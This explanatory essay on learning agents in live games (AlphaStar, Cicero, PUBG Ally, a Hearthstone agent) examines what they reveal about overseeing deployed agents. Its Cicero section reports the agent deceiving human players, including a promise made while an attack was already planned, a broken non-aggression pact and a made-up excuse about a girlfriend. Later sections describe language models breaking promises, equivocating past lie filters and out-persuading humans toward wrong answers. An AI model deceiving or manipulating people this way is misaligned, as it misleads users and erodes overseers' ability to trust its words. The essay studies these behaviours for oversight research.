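# Learning agents in live games: what they show about overseeing agents among real users

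## How learning agents reach live games and what overseeing them involves

A learning agent in a video game is a program that acts on its own and gets at least some of its behaviour from training rather than hand-written rules. It may drive a rival car, command an army, fight as a teammate or speak as a character. Since 2013, studios and laboratories have put such agents into games that the public plays. Examples include the Drivatars in the Forza racing series, which imitate real players' driving, and characters whose lines a language model writes during play.

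The older way to make a computer opponent is to write it by hand. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) describe an example from their employer, the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The goalkeeper in EA's football game is a finite state machine, which is a list of states, such as positioning and saving, and the events that move the character from one to another. Programmers can read such a system and find the line responsible for a mistake. But to cover every case, they had to build a machine so large that it became hard to extend, and players could see the goalkeeper jerk from one state to the next. Training is expected to produce smoother behaviour, but nobody can read the resulting program in the same way.

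Oversight is how the people responsible for an agent notice, limit, correct or stop what it does. In a live game, they have to do this while the agent interacts with people who did not build it, some of whom are trying to break it.

### Three ways to make an agent

In imitation learning, developers train an agent to reproduce recorded human behaviour. They collect many examples of game situations, each paired with the action a person took, and train the agent until its choices come close to the recorded ones. The result is a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does next. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, began this way, on 971,000 replays of games by the top 22% of players. The method needs a lot of recorded play, which is hard to get while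 a game is still in development.

Reinforcement learning can do without recordings. Developers define a reward, a number the agent receives for events such as winning a match or capturing a flag, and the agent tries actions and shifts towards those that raise its total. The total it maximises is the return,

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. In self-play the agent improves by playing against copies of itself, so its opposition grows stronger as it does. OpenAI (2019) put the self-play behind OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the game Dota 2, at about 45,000 years of game time, packed into ten months. Such an agent can be very strong and still have holes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of agents that improve themselves, warns that self-play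 can produce brittle competence: an agent whose only opponents were its own copies has had no practice against a strategy that none of them tried.

Prompting a language model requires no training by the studio. A large language model is a network that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce fitting continuations. The studio writes a prompt, a set of standing instructions about who the character is and how it should behave, and the model generates the character's lines live. The Darth Vader who talked with Fortnite players in 2025 ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a separate model for the voice, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). Because the model receives the player's words as well as the studio's instructions, a player can attempt prompt injection, which means writing or saying something intended to make the model ignore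 those instructions.

Studios also mix these methods. AlphaStar learned first from human replays, then from self-play. PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that the Korean company KRAFTON tested in its shooter PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS in June 2026, uses a small language model to talk and to decide what to do. A behaviour tree, a hand-written branching plan of tasks and conditions, controls its movement and aim, as two of its developers explained in an interview with NVIDIA, which supplies much of its software. Developers correct a prompt by editing text and a behaviour tree by editing code, but to change a policy learned through reinforcement learning, they usually have to alter the reward or the training scenarios and train again.

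### Agents that stop learning and agents that go on

A frozen policy is an agent that stops learning at release and changes only when its developer replaces it. AlphaStar was frozen while it played the public. Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, told players in its notice *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that the agent would not learn from their games. KRAFTON gave a similar assurance about Ally, according to *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, an article in the gaming outlet Inven Global.

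Freezing an agent helps the overseer because players meet the same version that passed the tests. When something goes wrong, testers can put the agent back into the same situation and study the error. Players can also recreate the situation, so an exploit, a repeatable way of making an agent fail that players of ordinary skill can copy, keeps working until the developer ships a replacement. The agent also becomes outdated as the game changes. PUBG's *Patch Notes* for Update 42.1, which introduced Ally to the public, said that Ally's information about the game predated Update 41.1, so it might offer little help with newer equipment.

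An agent that keeps learning from players could in principle adapt to both problems, but it is much harder to oversee. It soon differs from the version that was approved before release. Players train the agent, including those who want it to misbehave. A system that adapts to players also shapes the behaviour it observes next, which makes cause and effect harder to separate, a difficulty that Luo and colleagues raise about personalised games in general. If such an agent starts to play oddly, its operator has to work out whether the players or the agent changed first. New learning can also erase old skills, a failure called catastrophic forgetting, which is a risk even when engineers retrain an agent deliberately and check the result.

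Much current practice falls between these extremes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* distinguishes changes to a self-improving agent's parameters, the numbers inside the trained network, from changes to the scaffold around them, such as memory and planning routines. Ally's parameters stay fixed during play, but it keeps a record of each player's name, favourite weapons and preferred landing places. One tester asked it to look out for a particular gun, and from the next match onward it did so unprompted. Testing the network alone would miss this behaviour. KRAFTON also learned from players in batches. It rented internet cafés, had more than a thousand people play about 40,000 matches with the development version, and released improved versions as the data came in. The company could still inspect each version before anyone played with it, which is not possible when an agent learns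 continuously.

### Ladders, ratings and repairs

Competitive games rank their players on a ladder, a public competition in which a matchmaker pairs people of similar skill. A player's matchmaking rating, or MMR, estimates that skill and rises with wins and falls with losses. An agent on a ladder tends to settle at the rating where it wins about as often as it loses, so MMR is a convenient measure of its strength against the general public. A rating means little outside its own game, because each game has its own scale. OpenAI equated 5,000 MMR in Dota 2 with roughly the 95th percentile of players, while Li and colleagues put the top of StarCraft II's scale at around 7,000. The agent's games also change its opponents' ratings. Blizzard, for example, counted a win or loss against AlphaStar like any other.

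A patch is a scheduled update to the game. For one in April 2026, PUBG's *Patch Notes* (2026) announced eight and a half hours of maintenance on PC. Patches matter to anyone overseeing a learning agent because they change the game it trained in. OpenAI stopped its agents from playing one Dota 2 character after a patch changed that character's abilities. A hotfix is a correction that the studio sends to the live game at once, outside the normal schedule. According to GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Fortnite's maker, Epic Games, said it had pushed a hotfix within 30 minutes of Darth Vader swearing at players. A rollback returns a live system to an earlier version. It is a quick remedy if the studio has kept that version and the old agent still works in the current game, which it may not after a large patch.

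How quickly a studio can repair a trained agent depends heavily on preparation. The EA researchers had an experimental goalkeeper that at first took two to four days to train. By reusing stored data and training on selected scenarios, they cut a full session to about 12 hours, short enough to run overnight. Correcting a single weakness that players had learned to score from took two to four hours. These times exclude testing. Sestini and colleagues add that the method has diminishing returns, because each further correction raises the risk that the agent will forget what it learned earlier. A studio therefore could not rely on retraining alone if players found a new exploit every week.

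### Where a studio can step in

Developers' earliest chance to oversee an agent is to restrict what it can do. These restrictions apply even when nobody is monitoring the agent. DeepMind capped the number of effective actions AlphaStar could take per minute and per second, and made it see the game through a camera-like view, as people do. KRAFTON confined Ally to one map, one mode and a fixed list of items. EA's researchers trained only the goalkeeper's positioning and left the rest of the hand-written system in place, so a bad policy could put the keeper in the wrong spot but could not control the rest of its behaviour.

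A studio can get players' consent without disclosing much to them, or disclose an agent's presence without asking for much consent. StarCraft II players chose whether to allow matches against AlphaStar, but Blizzard would not tell them which matches it was in because DeepMind wanted to see how they normally played. KRAFTON required players to accept a separate notice before using its AI teammate, Ally, and nobody in that mode could mistake Ally for a person.

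In a staged release, a studio gives the agent to successively larger groups. KRAFTON began with automated checks that Ally used its tools properly and that its speech matched its actions. It then compared candidate versions in live playtests, ran larger playtests, and opened a two-week public beta in a side mode of the game. The intermediate steps were worthwhile because testers ranked the versions in a considerably different order from the one predicted by the company's own score for a good teammate. A studio that relied on the score alone would have released the wrong version.

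Once the agent is live, the studio depends on play data and on reports from players. Fortnite's reporting menu has a category called "Conversational AI", and Epic's staff review complaints filed there, according to Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* Reports are good at catching offensive speech, which people notice and dislike. Players are probably less likely to report exploits, because someone who has found an easy way to win has a reason to keep it secret. Play data can reveal exploits if someone looks for the right pattern, such as a sudden run of identical goals, but the data show only what the agent did, not why. Sestini and colleagues describe trained game agents as black boxes and consider systematic methods for evaluating them underdeveloped.

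Once a problem is detected, the operator can use the repairs already described (patch, hotfix and rollback) or withdraw the agent. Withdrawal can be planned in advance and need not signal failure. OpenAI announced OpenAI Five's retirement as a competitor in the same post that opened it to the public for four days. A fixed end date is a simple safeguard because the operator does not have to decide during a crisis whether things are bad enough to stop. PUBG allows for withdrawal more generally, with a standing warning that it may change or remove new features because of bugs or player feedback.

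### What games are good evidence for

Live games provide conditions that are rare elsewhere. Many people play them, and competition gives players a reason to keep looking for weaknesses for much longer than paid testers would. The records can also be close to complete. *Build, Don't Play*, an account of an AI agent that its developers ran on the public ladder of the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds, links 392 games to logs of the agent's decisions and of which model was in control, so readers of the logs can trace a bad result to a particular version. A studio that owns both the game and the agent can change either, along with the rules, the matchmaker and the players' accounts. It has less control when outsiders run the agent, as in the Hearthstone case, or when another company supplies the language model.

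Other features of games call for caution in applying their results elsewhere. The stakes are usually low, such as a lost match, a lower rating or a spoiled evening. The world is also bounded, and its designers can shrink it further, as KRAFTON did to make the rest of the engineering easier. Both limits are weaker when agents can hold a conversation. A racing agent can only steer, brake and accelerate, whereas a character that talks can produce almost any sentence, and it may be talking to a child. Some players also enjoy breaking things. They expose faults quickly, but they attack far more often than a bank's customers would, for example, so a failure rate measured in a game does not carry over directly to a setting where most users just want the agent to work.

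How the evidence was produced matters as much as the setting. A company's announcement can confirm that a feature went live, and surveys can show that players liked it, but Luo and colleagues point out that neither shows a lasting benefit to players.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Blind trials, in which players do not know which opponent is the agent | How strong is the agent against people playing as they normally do? |
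| Agents that outsiders run on public ladders | How does an agent fare, and who notices it, when the game's owner does not operate it? |
| Open public challenges | Can a crowd that knows it faces an agent find a repeatable way to beat it? |
| Laboratory attacks, often with an adversarial policy (an agent trained only to beat one particular agent) | Does a weakness exist that ordinary play has not revealed? |
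| Shipped features | What do studios limit, change or remove over months and years of use? |
| Studies of AI teammates | Do people trust the agent, enjoy its company and play better with it? |
| Incident reports | What went wrong in public, and how quickly did the operator respond? |
| Platform rules and laws | What must an operator do, and who can enforce it? |

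## Blind trials against human players: AlphaStar and Cicero

DeepMind ran a blind trial with AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder in 2019, and Meta ran one in 2022 with Cicero, its agent for the board game Diplomacy. Cicero's trial raised questions about honesty that AlphaStar's did not, because Cicero also had to negotiate in English with people who took it for another person, while AlphaStar only had to play.

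### The terms of AlphaStar's trial

In StarCraft II, each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), builds an economy and an army, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won all ten test games against two professionals. Critics objected that it had superhuman speed and precision, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. DeepMind restricted the agent before bringing it to the public ladder in July 2019, on terms Blizzard had published in advance.

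The opt-in button protected players by ensuring that AlphaStar faced only people who had agreed to the possibility, though they had not agreed to any particular match. Players could change their choice at any time from the menu for one-on-one matches. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the Nature paper on the trial, reports that most players opted in. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (2019), the AI researcher Alex Irpan suspected that DeepMind announced the trial partly for legal reasons.

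Hiding the agent protected the experiment, because people who knew they were facing a machine might have tried tactics they would never use against a person. Vice's *DeepMind's 'StarCraft II' AI Will Soon Take on Regular Players* pointed out that players could not study the agent's games to work out how to beat it, but also would not be nervous about playing an AI.

Blizzard gave no reason for running AlphaStar only in Europe, but the restriction kept any disruption of the ladder to one region, and the small number of games limited it further. In *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), a discussion on the StarCraft forum TL.net, one player asked whether AlphaStar's wins had skewed the data Blizzard uses to balance the races. That is unlikely, since the trial involved at most 360 games on a ladder with about 90,000 ranked players.

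Matches against AlphaStar counted towards MMR as usual, which put its rating on the same scale as everyone else's. This also kept its identity secret, because players whose rating stayed the same after a game would have known they had played AlphaStar. However, it meant that people could lose points to a machine without knowing it.

The cap on actions and the camera-like view made the contest fairer and made a win better evidence of good decisions rather than fast clicking. A monitoring layer let through at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and about 110 milliseconds passed between what the agent saw and what it did. Professional players and Blizzard employees advised on the conditions. The paper prints one professional's approval, but that player, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, belonged to the AlphaStar team and is one of the paper's authors, so his approval was not independent. AlphaStar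 still had some advantages. For example, it could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, although it did not seem to exploit this.

AlphaStar was frozen, so the experiment measured a fixed agent. Outsiders could also check the results because the replays were released as promised. Soon after publication, a reader on TL.net compared them with the paper and confirmed its totals for the final version of AlphaStar.

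### What the ladder measured

DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training, with a separate agent for each race. The later stages used league training, a form of self-play in which some opponents are trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses.

| Version | Training | Ladder games | Standing among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Supervised | Imitation of human replays only | 30 per race | Above 84% |
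| AlphaStar Mid | Imitation, then 27 days of league training | Up to 60 per race | Top 0.5% |
| AlphaStar Final | Imitation, then 44 days of league training | 30 per race | Above 99.8% |

AlphaStar Final won 25 of its 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 as each of the other races. Its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all at the level of Grandmaster, the ladder's highest league. The researchers calculated these ratings themselves, using the model behind Blizzard's matchmaking:

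P(win) ≈ Φ((r − rᵢ) / 568)

Here r is the agent's rating, rᵢ is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the two ratings into the agent's probability of winning. A player rated 568 points above an opponent should win about 84% of the time. The researchers chose the value of r that made the observed wins and losses most likely. As a check, they applied the method to Wünsch's last 200 matches and got a rating of 6,334, compared with Blizzard's figure of 6,336.

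The method is sound, but 30 games per race leave a wide margin of error. For 18 wins in 30 games, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 42% to 75%. By the formula above, that range covers roughly 500 rating points, more than the 440 that separate AlphaStar's best race from its worst. The trial established that AlphaStar was among the strongest players in Europe, but not much about which race it played best.

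### How players found the accounts

AlphaStar's midpoint version stayed anonymous for about 50 games. According to Scientific American, players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, they also saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. DeepMind halted the test while the midpoint version's rating was still rising, so the "top 0.5%" probably understates its strength. For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly.

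The matching game counts came from how DeepMind ran the experiment, so limiting the agent's play could not have hidden them. Switching accounts removed that clue but did not change AlphaStar's style, so anyone who had studied the exposed games might still have recognised the agent.

Switching accounts also made it harder for players to seek out the agent and probe it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar under repeated play. Comments from two players suggested that people could exploit it. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the professionals from the 2018 matches, said in DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar*, that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. A player on TL.net named several, including trouble with armies of flying units and with the late stages of long games, and thought people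 who knew what they were facing could exploit them. Neither player measured a failure rate, but Irpan, who had expected AlphaStar to beat everyone in blind games, admitted that his prediction was wrong.

### How Cicero connected its messages to its moves

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territory. Every turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their moves simultaneously. Everyone needs allies because one player's units can support another's, but no agreement is binding and betrayal is a normal part of play.

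Cicero had a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. Meta had trained the language model further on 12.9 million messages from games on webDiplomacy, a site where people play online. The link between them was the intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was addressing. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe the process as a loop:

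1. The planner predicted what every player would do, using the board, the conversations so far and the way people usually play.
2. It chose a good move for Cicero in response. This became Cicero's half of the intent.
3. For the partner's half, it looked at moves the partner was likely to make and took the one that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model wrote a message to fit. If the intent had Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the partner's help, for example, the message might ask for that help.
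5. Filters discarded bad messages.
6. After each message sent or received, the planner started again. When time ran out, Cicero played its latest plan.

To teach the language model this connection, the researchers used another model to label each message in the training games with the moves it implied. They could not use the moves that players later made as the labels, because some players had lied. They trained the labelling model only on exchanges that an automatic lie detector had judged truthful.

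Cicero did not have to keep its word. When it settled on a move a, it picked the one with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is how much the move was expected to gain, and τ(a) is how likely a human player would be to make it after the same conversation. A move that contradicted what Cicero had said would usually have a low τ and so incur a penalty. But the researchers set λ, the weight of that penalty, to only 0.003, to let Cicero depart from the expected move when another was better. In effect, it could break an agreement if the gain was large enough.

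The filters were also imperfect. In a small test, a group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the intent and removed 24% of all messages. A third filter dropped messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable, such as one warning a neighbour of an attack. This filter made Cicero discreet but not necessarily honest, since it could chat with a neighbour without mentioning that it planned to attack them.

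### The trial on webDiplomacy

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

The website had a general notice that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents, but nobody told the players that Cicero was in their particular games. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives two reasons: Meta wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and it expected people to treat a known bot differently. The second concern was reasonable, since several players in an earlier experiment without messages said they had tried to find the agent so that they could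 attack it. After the Cicero trial ended, the researchers told all participants, asked for consent to publish their conversations and gave them a way to get in touch.

During the games, no player wrote anything to suggest they thought Cicero was an AI. One person voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game, but other players did not pick up on it. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Cicero went undetected partly because of the time pressure and because people make similar mistakes. The silence is weak evidence that nobody else suspected anything, though, because in a game of bluff, someone who has spotted a bot may prefer to keep quiet and take advantage of it.

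### Was Cicero honest?

The researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". It was designed to write messages about the current turn that matched the move it was planning at that moment. One of its developers went further, saying it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed both claims in *AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth, and they found cases that met this definition in the game transcripts. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute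 technical failure, it explained its absence by telling another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design explains some of this. The planner chose moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about the future did not reflect any plan of Cicero's. The girlfriend message was not about moves, so only the general filters could have stopped it. The North Sea case is harder to explain. Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan cannot account for it, because Cicero planned the attack before it made the promise. But the promise applied only if someone invaded, and Cicero's intents may not have covered that case. The claim that Cicero would never backstab an ally went well beyond the narrow kind of honesty that Meta had built in.

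These cases prove that Cicero misled people, but not how often. To measure that, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) and told the players beforehand that a computer was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games. Players marked each message they received as true or a lie, and marked their own lies as they sent them. The researchers also used software to compare what each player had agreed to do with what they did.

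| Measure | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages with a commitment that the sender then broke, as detected by software | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that changed the recipient's move | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Players thought that Cicero lied twice as often as humans did, while the software found that it broke its commitments half as often. Neither measure is reliable. Players recognised only five of the lies they told one another. About half of the software's detections were false alarms, and it could not detect a false offer of alliance, the kind of deception that most concerned Park and colleagues. Better detectors are difficult to validate. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) presents a method for flagging deceptive proposals and used Meta's archive of 40,000 games, but few of the messages are labelled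 for deception, so people had to check the results afterwards.

The 24 games also give some support to Meta's case for secrecy. Players marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with 2% of their messages to other people (45 messages). By the end of a game, they were fairly good at telling bots from people. Their F-score, which combines the share of bots they found with the share of their accusations that were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

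It is also unclear how much Cicero's deception helped it. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, some with messages and some without. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect may have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Messages may matter more when people are playing, but these results suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics.

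### Later experiments on deception and persuasion

Recent language models can play such games without a separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), general-purpose models played full games of Diplomacy and broke between 35% and 51% of their promises, depending on the model. These rates are not comparable to Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. Other language models judged which promises had been broken. Some of the failures may have been due to confusion rather than deceit.

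Equivocation seems to be a bigger problem than outright lying. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out. The models playing the impostors mostly equivocated, which rarely helped them win, but an overseer's filter for false statements would still miss it. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared transcripts of the party game Mafia and found that hidden killers played by models were harder to identify than those played by people.

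Training can make models better at steering a group. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* that rewarding models only for winning did not reliably make them better players. Models rewarded for changing how others voted did learn to do so. Human observers rated the trained behaviour as more persuasive, but the players whose votes it changed were other models.

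*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion directly on people. The first experiment had 1,242 participants, most of whom answered a ten-question quiz for money. Some of them chatted live with a partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, people went along with Claude 45.7% of the time and with human persuaders 35.4% of the time. Claude's lead was smaller when the partner argued for the right answer, at 88.6% to 85.1%.

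This is the strongest evidence here that a language model can mislead people better than a motivated human can, and it is the opposite of what Wongkamjan and colleagues found for Cicero. But a quiz taker has little evidence besides the partner's arguments, whereas a Diplomacy player can look at the board and knows that everyone has a motive to lie. Claude's influence also faded over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. An agent that plays with the same people for weeks might lose its advantage, but a ten-question quiz is too short to test this.

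### Anonymity and consent

The need to measure skill accurately is a strong reason to keep agents anonymous. People hunted Meta's earlier agent when they knew it might be present, and they lied more to Cicero when they had been warned about it. The results of an open trial would have reflected both how people treat a bot and how well the bot played.

In a blind trial, people cannot agree to the encounter or refuse it when it happens. DeepMind reduced this problem by asking beforehand. Its players knew that any opponent might be AlphaStar, and they could opt out. Meta's players had just the general notice on the website, and Meta asked for their consent after they had spent hours confiding in and bargaining with Cicero. By then, they could only keep their conversations out of the publication.

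Consent matters more when an agent talks. AlphaStar could stay anonymous by using an unremarkable account name. Cicero had to answer whatever people asked it, and the girlfriend message shows that an agent may have to lie to hide what it is. Diplomacy players accept lies about moves as part of the game, but the rules do not cover lies about being human. An operator could tell the agent to avoid personal questions, but evasive answers might reveal that it is an AI.

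Liu and colleagues used a compromise that would suit many game trials. They told quiz takers that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its advice might not be helpful, but did not say which kind of partner they had. This is close to DeepMind's opt-in, and it would have been feasible on webDiplomacy. It might have made players more suspicious of everyone and changed their behaviour somewhat, but that loss of precision seems acceptable when testing an agent that negotiates with people. Telling players after each game whether they had played an AI would be better still for them, but in a small league word would spread and end the trial.

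Anonymity also weakens oversight during the trial. Players who do not know an agent is present cannot report its faults as those of an agent, and they may attribute strange behaviour to an odd or rude opponent. The operator has to read the logs itself and be ready to stop the trial.

### What trials of this size miss

Small trials can measure average strength well but can easily miss rare failures. A fault that appears in one game in a hundred would have about a 40% chance of never appearing in AlphaStar Final's 90 games, and a 67% chance of never appearing in Cicero's 40. Even common situations may be represented by only a few games once the results are divided up. For example, AlphaStar Final played only four games as Protoss against Terran.

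Some limits of these trials would remain even with more games of the same kind. Matchmaking gave the final AlphaStar mostly strong opponents, so the trial showed little about how it would handle a beginner's strange decisions. All its opponents had opted in, and people who dislike playing against machines might have behaved differently. Cicero played only fast games, and its developers expected it to have more difficulty with longer negotiations, which involve more detailed and complex discussions.

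Neither trial could show what happens when players know which opponent is the agent, share what they learn and try the same trick again in later games. A studio that releases an agent permanently has to expect players to do this.

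## Agents that outsiders put on public ladders

DeepMind tested AlphaStar in partnership with the game's owner, and only against players who had opted in. Many agents reach public ladders without either arrangement. The company that polices the ladder did not build these agents, so it cannot inspect them, correct them or return them to an earlier version. It sees each agent's account, results and style of play. The people who could fix the agents have no authority over the ladder and may never hear from the players who lost to them.

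### A Hearthstone agent built by language models

Battlegrounds is a mode of Blizzard's card game Hearthstone. Eight players spend gold on minions and arrange up to seven of them in a team, which then automatically fights one opponent's team. A player who loses a fight loses health. Players drop out one by one and finish in first to eighth place. A game lasts about 15 turns, over which each player takes about 450 actions.

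In *Build, Don't Play*, Changlian Ma and Limin Wang describe how a group of language-model agents developed a Battlegrounds player from scratch in 20 days. The research agents had separate roles, such as reproducing the rules, training the player, modelling its opponents and auditing the results. They wrote a simulator that covers all 978 minions, heroes and other objects in the game, ran about 10,000 experiments and released 23 versions of the player.

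The player is a small network trained by reinforcement learning. It chooses a move in 0.03 seconds, whereas the language models that built it typically take two to six seconds and choose worse moves. It trained against seven simulated opponents rather than by self-play. Their teams came from statistics on strong human players and recordings of real games, and the research agents kept adjusting them to resemble the people the player met on the ladder.

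A human sent 418 messages over the whole project, 0.6% of the total. This share doesn't measure the messages' influence, because about a quarter of them set or changed a goal, and one of those could redirect days of work. Only 6% of the human's messages, roughly 25 in 20 days, corrected an agent, so the project relied mainly on automated checks to catch mistakes.

### Five gates and 184 fixes

The research agents wanted to improve J(π), the average placement that a policy π achieves on the live ladder. Live games are slow, so they mostly worked with an estimate,

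Ĵ(π; E, O, X)

which depends on the simulator E, the simulated opponents O and the tests X. If any of these is wrong, training can improve the estimate while the real result stays the same or gets worse. Ma and Wang call this proxy drift. Their defence was a series of five gates:

1. **Build.** A change to the code had to pass every test before it entered the shared simulator.
2. **Contract.** Each version of the player belonged to the simulator build it had trained on. The controller, the program that connected the player to the real game, refused a version trained for another build.
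3. **Comparison.** The research agents compared versions only within one build and over several random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's chance events.
4. **Delivery.** A new version had to prove itself again on seeds that had played no part in its selection.
5. **Reality.** Released versions played on the ladder, and the research agents replayed their games in the simulator to look for differences.

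The checks before release affected nobody outside the project, but the reality gate used other people's matches as the test. Live games led to 184 fixes, of which 46 concerned the game's rules and cards and 14 the simulated opponents. The remaining 124 concerned the link between the player and the game. Of these, 73 corrected how the software described the game to the player, and 51 corrected how the controller read the game and carried out moves. More simulated games would not have revealed most of those faults, because a simulated game does not use that link.

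### The version that did better in simulation

Version 10 came first in 24.2% of its simulated test games, compared with 12.8% for its predecessor. On the ladder, however, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The research system paused live play and traced the fall to two problems. The game client had failed in 18 of the 32 games, for example by stopping or leaving a turn unfinished. The player was also weak in the early and middle parts of the game, which the simulated test had hidden. After repairs and retraining, the rating rose from 8,348 to 10,910 with version 11.

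The published results make it hard to tell how much each cause contributed. They group the versions as follows, with a lower placement being better:

| Versions | Live games | Games with a client failure | Average placement, all games | Average placement without those failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 14 | 3.38 | 3.46 |
| 5–6 | 24 | 14 | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| 8–10 | 68 | 21 | 4.22 | 3.57 |
| 11 | 89 | 2 | 3.07 | 3.10 |
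| 12–14 | 38 | 10 | 3.08 | 3.36 |
| 16–17 | 48 | 18 | 3.15 | 3.67 |
| 19–23 | 56 | 10 | 2.54 | 2.37 |

In games without the failures, versions 8 to 10 did about as well as several other groups. In the 21 games with failures, their average placement was about 5.7, so the client probably caused much of their poor performance. But these figures combine version 10 with versions 8 and 9, so they could hide a weakness specific to version 10.

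Discarding the failures also biases the results. In most of the other groups, it makes them look worse, because the client was more likely to reconnect during a long game, and a player that survives longer places higher. The failures also returned after the repairs. They affected 2 of version 11's 89 games, but 18 of the 48 that versions 16 and 17 played.

Replays of live games showed a different fault. On some turns the player sold its entire team, far more often than in simulation. This happened because the controller and the simulator encoded one input differently after the player chose a trinket, one of the game's special items, so the network received input unlike what it had trained on. The research agents added an exact comparison of the two encodings to the contract gate.

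Some errors occurred entirely within the simulation. One look-ahead method seemed to raise the first-place rate by 23.6 percentage points. It tried out moves in copies of the game, but the copies included the state of the random-number generator, so they revealed which minions the shop would offer and how fights would end. The gain disappeared once the research agents fixed this.

By the end of the project, the simulated test closely matched results on the ladder. The final version's average placement was 2.33 in the test, and the last five versions averaged 2.37 on the ladder, excluding games with client failures. This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, since the test had matched live results at an earlier stage only because two errors cancelled out. It had made late-game opponents too strong and exaggerated how quickly the player's own team grew.

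### How strong the agent became

The player's rating rose from 6,000 to 14,007 over 392 logged games. It later reached about 15,000, which put it in the server's top 100. Ma and Wang conclude that it plays at the level of the server's best players. On a public tracking site, its last 20 records had an average placement of 1.60 with 80% first places, compared with 2.34 and 59% for the ten highest-rated players combined.

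That comparison is weaker than it looks. If each record counts as one game, 16 first places in 20 games give a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%, which includes the top players' 59%. The site also estimates placements from changes in rating, and one record can cover several games, so two good results might look like one excellent result. In the project's own logs, the last five versions finished first in only about a third of their games. The player was also still climbing and had probably met weaker opponents on average than the top ten had. The rise to 15,000 is solid evidence that the player is very strong, but not that it is better than the ten people above it.

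### What the person at the keyboard could oversee

In every live game, the agent named each move and a person pressed the shortcut key that carried it out, without making any decisions. If the game did not allow the move, the team abandoned the match, so the other seven players had an opponent leave partway through. The team then fixed the error before playing again.

Ma and Wang had a good reason to rule out human judgement, because a person who corrected bad moves would have contributed to the rating. But this also meant that the person could not stop a bad move that the game accepted, so when the agent chose to sell its whole team, a person entered the keys to do it.

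The game would have been too fast for careful review anyway. A late turn lasts about two minutes and can involve about a hundred operations, which leaves little more than a second for each. The language models that built the agent would also have been too slow to check every move.

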